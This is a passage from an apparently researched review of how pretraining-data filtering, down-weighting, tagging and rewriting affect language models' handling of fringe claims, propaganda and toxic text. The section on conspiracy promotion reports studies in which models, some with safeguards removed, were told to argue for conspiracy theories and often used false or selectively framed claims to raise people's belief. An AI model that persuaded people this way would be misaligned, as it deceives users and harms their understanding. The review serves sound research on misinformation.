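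The filter also gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Scores were one point higher where home values were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. The factors in this analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but their combined effects produce a sizeable gap in scores between a wealthy city and a poor rural county.

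The researchers compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality and found little agreement. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than those on the comparison question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

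In a larger study, Lucy and colleagues broadly confirmed that these classifiers select by subject. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit retained 32% of those from news and media sites, about three times the overall rate. This preference helps fake newspapers as well as reputable ones. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring tenth, a filter resembling GPT-3's removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites.

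Surprisingly, the filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because businesses publish many product listings. A country's wealth had no significant link to its pages' scores. But several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, and the language filters did so even when compared with pages on the same topics from elsewhere. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and in others the filters misclassified local names as foreign text.

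Some of these findings still apply to current filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in 2026 that FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gives higher scores to certain styles and subjects. Dividing pages by topic, as Ettinger and colleagues do, should reduce the effect of subject. The problem with English from Asia probably persists wherever developers apply a language classifier to whole pages, as FineWeb's do. The figures for school newspapers apply only to GPT-3's filter, because developers train newer classifiers on different examples.

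Quality classifiers do not explain all of a corpus's political lean either. RefinedWeb's developers filtered it with rules and a language classifier but no quality classifier, yet Ceron and colleagues labelled 3.13% of its documents left-leaning and 1.38% right-leaning.

### Effects on the trained model

Filtering helps when computing power is limited, but Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage disappears when there is enough of it. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for many passes over their sample of Common Crawl, with and without filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. The amount of text left after filtering probably explains much of this, since DataComp-LM's recipe kept only about 14 million tokens of the sample.

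By one estimate, training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would outperform the RefinedWeb filtering recipe only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run cited in the same paper. Developers therefore have good reason to keep filtering for now.

Mohri and colleagues measured success by how well a model predicts text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic collection. A model could improve on this measure while becoming more likely to accept false claims about vaccines. They expect false text that looks like good text to do harm, for example if a model sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, but they argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. In a brief check, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Even in medical genetics, the subject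 with the most refuting pages, supporting pages outnumbered them by 12 to 1.

That is reassuring about genetics, but it is little evidence about fringe claims, because hardly anyone actively disputes the answers to genetics exam questions. Jia and colleagues, for example, found more text in Dolma supporting the use of magnets for arthritis than opposing it.

Nait Saada and colleagues likewise tested their models on science and general knowledge, so neither study shows how filtering affects truthfulness. Adding TruthfulQA to such a comparison would not settle the question, because filters change the style of the training text, and a higher score might only mean that the model had come to favour answers with a certain style. The style-based classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built scored higher than the top model on one public leaderboard as of May 2026, although the leaderboard tests a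 different skill. A better test would train one model on the pages a filter keeps and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text, then question both about claims for which the filter had changed the ratio of supporting to opposing pages.

### The arithmetic of a fringe filter

Developers could instead train a classifier to find fringe pages. Suppose 1% of a corpus of 1,000,000 pages is fringe, and the classifier catches 90% of the fringe pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

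| | Fringe pages | Other pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Left | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

The classifier catches 90% of fringe pages and wrongly removes only 5% of ordinary ones, but ordinary pages are so much more common that only about 15% of the removed pages (9,000 of 58,500) are fringe. The filter still cuts the fringe share to about 0.1% of the remaining pages, a tenth of the original share. Alber and colleagues' experiment with a much smaller share suggests that this remainder may still matter on some topics.

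The loss of 49,500 good pages matters mainly because they won't be a random selection. A page that debunks a conspiracy theory shares most of its vocabulary with pages that promote it, so the classifier will probably flag far more than 5% of the debunking pages. A random loss of the same size would do little harm, since the filter removes less than 6% of the corpus and developers who follow DataComp-LM's recipe already discard 98% of the crawl.

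Suppose that 300 pages endorse a claim and 700 reject it. If the classifier removes 90% of the endorsements and 60% of the rebuttals, 30 endorsements and 280 rebuttals remain, and the share of pages endorsing the claim falls from 30% to about 10%. If the classifier has only learned to recognise the topic and removes 90% of both, 30 endorsements and 70 rebuttals remain. The share is still 30%, and the model has a tenth as much text on the subject to learn from. A developer should therefore measure the removal rate for rebuttals separately, because the overall error rate of 5% would be the same in both cases.

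### TildeOpen and Russian propaganda

In March 2026, the Latvian company Tilde described a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Its developers deliberately filtered out propaganda, and they know of no earlier model filtered for state propaganda in this way.

They first removed sites on public lists and their own lists from the data in every language. These included Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they added a topic filter for Russian alone. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics,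 history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues mainly argue that Russian law has distorted the Russian-language web. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and the state has also widened its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Web text on these subjects therefore over-represents the state's position, whatever Russians think. They also cite the size of the Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, but the audit is weaker support because NewsGuard couldn't trace the chatbots' false claims to training data.

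One objection is that the filter builds a political judgement into the model, because the developers chose to treat war, history and LGBT subjects as suspect, and only in Russian. They describe blocking sanctioned sites as a legal obligation but make no such claim for the topic filter. They say they treat Russian differently because people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. That is fair for Danish or Dutch but much less convincing for Turkish, another of the 34 languages, since Turkey has jailed many journalists.

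Keeping the text also seems to be a political choice, because Russian censorship then shapes the training data. That is a reason to address the imbalance, but it doesn't justify this method, because keywords show a document's topic and not its stance. An article by exiled Russian journalists against the war uses many of the same words as an article in favour of it. The filter would delete both, along with Russian-language histories of the Soviet Union and advice for gay teenagers. Scoring each document's stance, as Ceron and colleagues did for policy issues, would take more work but could spare the dissenting text that the developers say is scarce.

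Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail, for example from forums, and that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They did not test the model for political bias because they found no suitable benchmark for most of its languages, and they lacked the resources to train comparison models. So it is unknown whether deleting 5% of the Russian documents made the model's answers about the war more accurate or only removed information about how Russians discuss it.

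## Removing fringe text or keeping it for recognition and rebuttal

Tilde's developers deleted the text they distrusted, but developers could also keep fringe text and try to control what a model learns from it. Deletion prevents a model from learning claims from the removed pages. It also lowers the share of false text in training, and models give more false answers as that share rises.

Keeping fringe text could help because people will ask about conspiracy theories even if the training data leaves them out. A model trained on text about a theory may recognise it when a user only hints at it, explain why people find it convincing and answer the user's particular argument. Raza and colleagues argue that filtering removes specific claims without teaching a model to reject similar ones.

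No published experiment seems to have trained one model with fringe text and one without, then compared their beliefs and their ability to rebut fringe claims. The closest experiments concern toxic language, partisan news and hazardous biology.

### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they scored every document with Perspective, a tool that estimates how insulting, profane or threatening a text is, and removed those above a cut-off. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text.

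The models trained on the most heavily filtered corpora generated the least toxic text, but they were the worst at identifying toxic text. A model trained with the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, was the best at identifying it.

Toxicity filtering also hurt performance on ordinary questions. A cut-off that kept 95% of C4 lowered the average score by 0.7%, and one that kept 61% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less text may have caused the drop. But removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus raised the average by 1.7%, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

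Much of the toxic text in this study was not fringe. Books scored high for quality but were also an unusually toxic part of the Pile, because novels contain swearing and sex. A toxicity filter therefore removes some good literature.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, which fit the definition of fringe text, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%, and kept the amount of C4 text the same.

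A moderate amount of 4chan text raised the models' scores on MMLU, the broad exam, and their ability to identify toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%. However, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens. Training another model with the same amount of extra ordinary text would have shown how much of the gain in knowledge came from 4chan.

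### Why toxic text made models easier to correct

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal states. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i.

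Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical vocabulary, then pushing the model's state one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the pattern became more common in the training data.

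Results from the Olmo models give this idea some support. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. The classifiers were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the model trained with none, by an average of about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The difference is small, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones that matter for steering, also grew.

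Steering shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it generates text. The researchers steered the 30 most useful heads away from toxicity and compared this with other methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means more damage to general ability.

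| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any intervention and less toxic after every one. Steering at the same strength also damaged it more, so it is fairer to compare results with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than the clean model's with medium steering. On a second set of prompts, toxicity was 20.1 for the 4chan model and 20.4 for the clean model, so the 4chan model's advantage there was mostly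 a slightly lower loss.

Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining data, and it helped less at higher shares. The smallest share tested above zero was 5%, which is a lot of 4chan for a web corpus, so the experiment can't show whether the forum posts that survive ordinary filtering already provide most of the benefit.

### Partisan text and misinformation detection

In an older study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) directly tested the detection of false claims. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on left- or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then fine-tuned each version on statements rated by PolitiFact, a fact-checking site.

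None of the partisan versions beat the original model. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight, was 88.8% for the original, 88.6% after training on left-leaning news, 87.8% after left-leaning Reddit posts, 86.5% after right-leaning news and 86.0% after right-leaning Reddit posts. Every drop except the one for left-leaning news was statistically significant.

The partisan models also made different mistakes. Those trained on left-leaning text flagged misinformation from right-leaning media more readily than misinformation from left-leaning media, and the right-leaning models showed the opposite pattern. Both right-leaning models classified a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime as true, and both left-leaning models did the same with a claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices that the dataset labels false.

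Combining the partisan models raised accuracy to 90.9%, and Feng and colleagues credit the range of viewpoints. They may be right, but combining several models often helps even when their training is similar, and the paper doesn't compare the mixed group with a group of models that share a political leaning. The training text also came from established news media and from Reddit posts that had passed a hate-speech filter. The study is therefore better evidence that one-sided text distorts a model's judgement than that fringe text improves it.

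### Removing a whole topic

The best evidence that deletion can work comes from hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

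The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the removed topic when the answer options were not in the prompt. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. They still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, while a method that suppressed the knowledge after pretraining quickly stopped working.

But the filtered models could still read and apply the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

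The team also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by having a language model rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then adding the results to the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit hints in the questions, and that errors written separately for each document did not create a coherent false belief. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics are consistent with the second explanation, since models learned one consistent false rule much more readily than scattered errors.

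### Do these results carry over to false beliefs?

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they didn't test, for why filtering worked in their experiment but seems to work less well for toxicity. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people, doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text.

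Fringe claims involve both precise knowledge and propensities. The details of a moon-landing hoax theory, such as the film studio and the waving flag, are precise knowledge. Agreeing with whatever a user's question presupposes is a propensity, which a model could learn even from accurate text. Deleting fringe text should therefore make a model less likely to volunteer the details of a theory, but might do little to stop it from agreeing with a user who brings them up.

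Developers remove hazardous biology text to keep the model ignorant of the topic, but a model that is ignorant of a false claim may fail to recognize it as false. The rest of the corpus would probably supply the right answer about the moon landings. For an obscure cure in a data void, the model might have learned nothing that contradicts a web page recommending it. A filter that deletes by topic would make this worse by removing the rebuttals as well.

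Falsehood is also harder to detect than toxicity. A model can often recognise an insult from its wording, but it needs to know the evidence to recognise a false claim about a vaccine. Training on more false claims might teach the model how unreliable sources write, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues, whose result is closest to the benefit Li and colleagues found, report that their small models needed very little false text to learn to tell true contexts from false ones. If the same holds for real text, an imperfect filter would leave more than enough false text for models to learn the distinction.

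Whether deletion helps on balance also depends on how people ask. Suppose that deleting the pages about a hoax cuts false answers to neutral questions from 10% to 2%, but raises the rate at which the model agrees with users who assert the hoax from 20% to 30%. If x is the share of questions that assert it, the overall error rates are

without deletion: 10(1 − x) + 20x = 10 + 10x
with deletion: 2(1 − x) + 30x = 2 + 28x.

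The two are equal when x is about 0.44, so deletion is better if fewer than about 44% of the questions assert the hoax and worse if more do. Nobody knows the real figures for any hoax, but measuring them at a small scale would not take much computing. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took under 12 hours on 16 processors, and asking models like theirs about theories popular on 4chan would be a good first test.

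Even a model that recognises a falsehood may act on it, as the tests with false notices showed. In those tests, Kanaan and colleagues also put examples of misleading messages and their refutations in the prompt, but this protected the models no better than a plain warning. Exposure during pretraining could work differently, but examples of falsehoods do not always help.

### What a good rebuttal needs

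Language models can talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence for it, then discussed it with a model. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

The effect persisted when they told participants that the model would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the model's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In that version the model still said the theory was false, so a bare denial was much less effective than specific counterevidence.

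This supports keeping knowledge that bears on conspiracy theories more than it supports keeping conspiracy sites. The participants told the model what they believed and why, so it didn't need to have learned the theory in advance. It needed facts that rebut the theory, and much of that information is in scientific papers, histories and fact-checks. The case for keeping pages is therefore strongest for those that discuss and rebut fringe claims.

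### Knowledge that also serves promotion

A model that can argue against a conspiracy theory can usually also argue for it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except when testing an instruction to be accurate.

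| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at raising participants' belief in a theory as at lowering it, with or without its safeguards. However, very large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

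Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut how much it raised belief in the theories by roughly two thirds, but left how much it lowered belief about the same. The share of plainly false statements in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and participants came away believing it 14.4 points less. When it did argue for the theory, it still had about 64% of its usual effect.

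The remaining effect shows a limit of any control that checks statements one at a time. A model can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. For example, it could support a false story about a secret medical programme by describing unethical experiments that a government really carried out. When the model argued for the theory in the study of standard GPT-4o, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements still raised belief by 11.5 points.

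These findings weaken the case for deleting fringe text as a defence against deliberate misuse. Many of the claims useful for promoting a conspiracy theory are true, and models can invent the rest. When Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theories, more than 80% of their checked claims were false. But the studies didn't vary the models' training data, so they can't show whether a model never trained on conspiracy sites would have been less persuasive.

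Part of the control must therefore come after pretraining. The accuracy instruction worked because GPT-4o could roughly distinguish false arguments from true ones. But an instruction is easy to leave out, so it protects people only if whoever deploys the model wants it to be accurate. Without that instruction, and even with permission to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. The study can't show which part of GPT-5.2's development caused this.

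Later correction also helped. After the first study, the researchers told participants in the pro-conspiracy group that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy ended 5.8 points below where it started. Outside an experiment, people misled by a model may never receive such a correction.

### Rewriting harmful text with context

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page but change how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite harmful ones in forms such as lectures and conversations that explain why the content is sensitive. For the worst pages, they also generated educational articles about the ethics involved and dialogues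 in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

Right after safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after the researchers trained them further on ordinary mathematics problems, which weakens safety training as a side effect.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
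| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethical lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags on unsafe text | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly worse than training on all the pages. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. The refusals and lessons are close to what the test measures, so the later gains don't show that exposure to harmful text caused the improvement. None of these tests measured false beliefs.

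Rewriting misinformation might work better than adding separate warnings, which mostly failed. The instructions to the Llama model required every sentence to be safe when read alone. Applying that rule to false claims would put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, where it works best.

But the rewriting model has to recognize that the claim is false. Jia and colleagues found that models of about this size often went along with medical falsehoods when the wording presupposed them, and a page selling a cure presupposes throughout that the cure works. Rewriting can also lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, a museum-style caption about a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and child, and the printed excerpt omits the place and year.

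How much compute rewriting adds, relative to training, depends on the size of the model being trained. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. Rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 16 billion operations per token, more than the 10 billion needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that token. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 192 billion operations per token, so rewriting would add only about 8% for each rewritten token.

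### Down-weighting, tags and retrieval

Down-weighting means keeping fringe pages in the corpus but sampling them less often. Suppose 300 fringe pages endorse a claim and 700 other pages reject it. If the developer samples the fringe pages at a fifth of the normal rate, the model trains on about 60 endorsements and 700 rejections, and the share of endorsements falls from 30% to about 8%. The model still gets examples of how believers argue. Li and colleagues' dose curve suggests that an intermediate amount of toxic text can be best, but no comparable curve exists for false claims.

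Tagging fringe text leaves the amount in the training data unchanged and tries to teach the model which text to distrust. *Taken out of context (2023)* offers early evidence that a model can learn this. The paper fine-tuned models on conflicting statements from two invented news outlets, along with examples that agreed more often with one of them. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false fact was true, and afterward the model did not believe the fact.

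In Li and colleagues' comparison, labelling each text as toxic or non-toxic during pretraining cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the other. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* found that when a model is pretrained on texts tagged with their source addresses, putting a suitable address in the prompt can reduce harmful output. It did not study how the tags interact with post-training, which matters because almost everyone uses post-trained models.

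Full Fact's before-and-after tests suggest that retrieval could supply a rebuttal newer than the training data. But it can just as easily supply the falsehood, and reliability labels on search results do little to stop models from adopting it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools (2026)*, models adopted 81.9% of corrupted search results on average, and still adopted 78.0% when the results were labelled "Low" reliability and the models were told to consider the label. *Not All Contexts Are Equal (2024)* had likewise found that ChatGPT made little use of credibility labels, and responded by training models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents. Using retrieval well may therefore depend on post-training.

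| Option | Expected effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Fewer falsehoods learned, possibly weaker recognition, little protection against claims in the prompt | Under 1% of training computation for O'Brien and colleagues, plus the loss of accurate pages and rebuttals | Strong for removing precise knowledge, untested for most fringe beliefs |
| Down-weight | Lower supporting ratio, with some examples kept | About the same as deletion, with less lost text | Weak, since the nearest dose curve concerns toxicity |
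| Tag | Better separation of reliable and unreliable sources | Very low for web addresses, higher for credibility scores | Moderate for controlling style, weak for beliefs |
| Rewrite with context | Information kept, with the correction built into the text | High for small models, plus errors by the rewriting model | Moderate for harmful requests, untested for false beliefs |
| Correct in post-training | More false claims rejected, perhaps some true ones too | Low computation, but needs checked claims and corrections | Moderate: Raza and colleagues tested new false claims, but not matching true ones |
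| Rely on retrieval | Access to recent rebuttals and recent falsehoods | A search for each question, and training to judge sources | Good evidence of both benefits and failures |

Developers can combine these options, and they have reason to because filters make errors and have biases. If a filter wrongly deletes a rebuttal, the model cannot train on it, but if the filter only down-weights the rebuttal, the model still might. Deletion makes most sense for sites that copy the same propaganda thousands of times, because each extra copy increases the model's exposure without teaching it anything new about how to recognise the propaganda.
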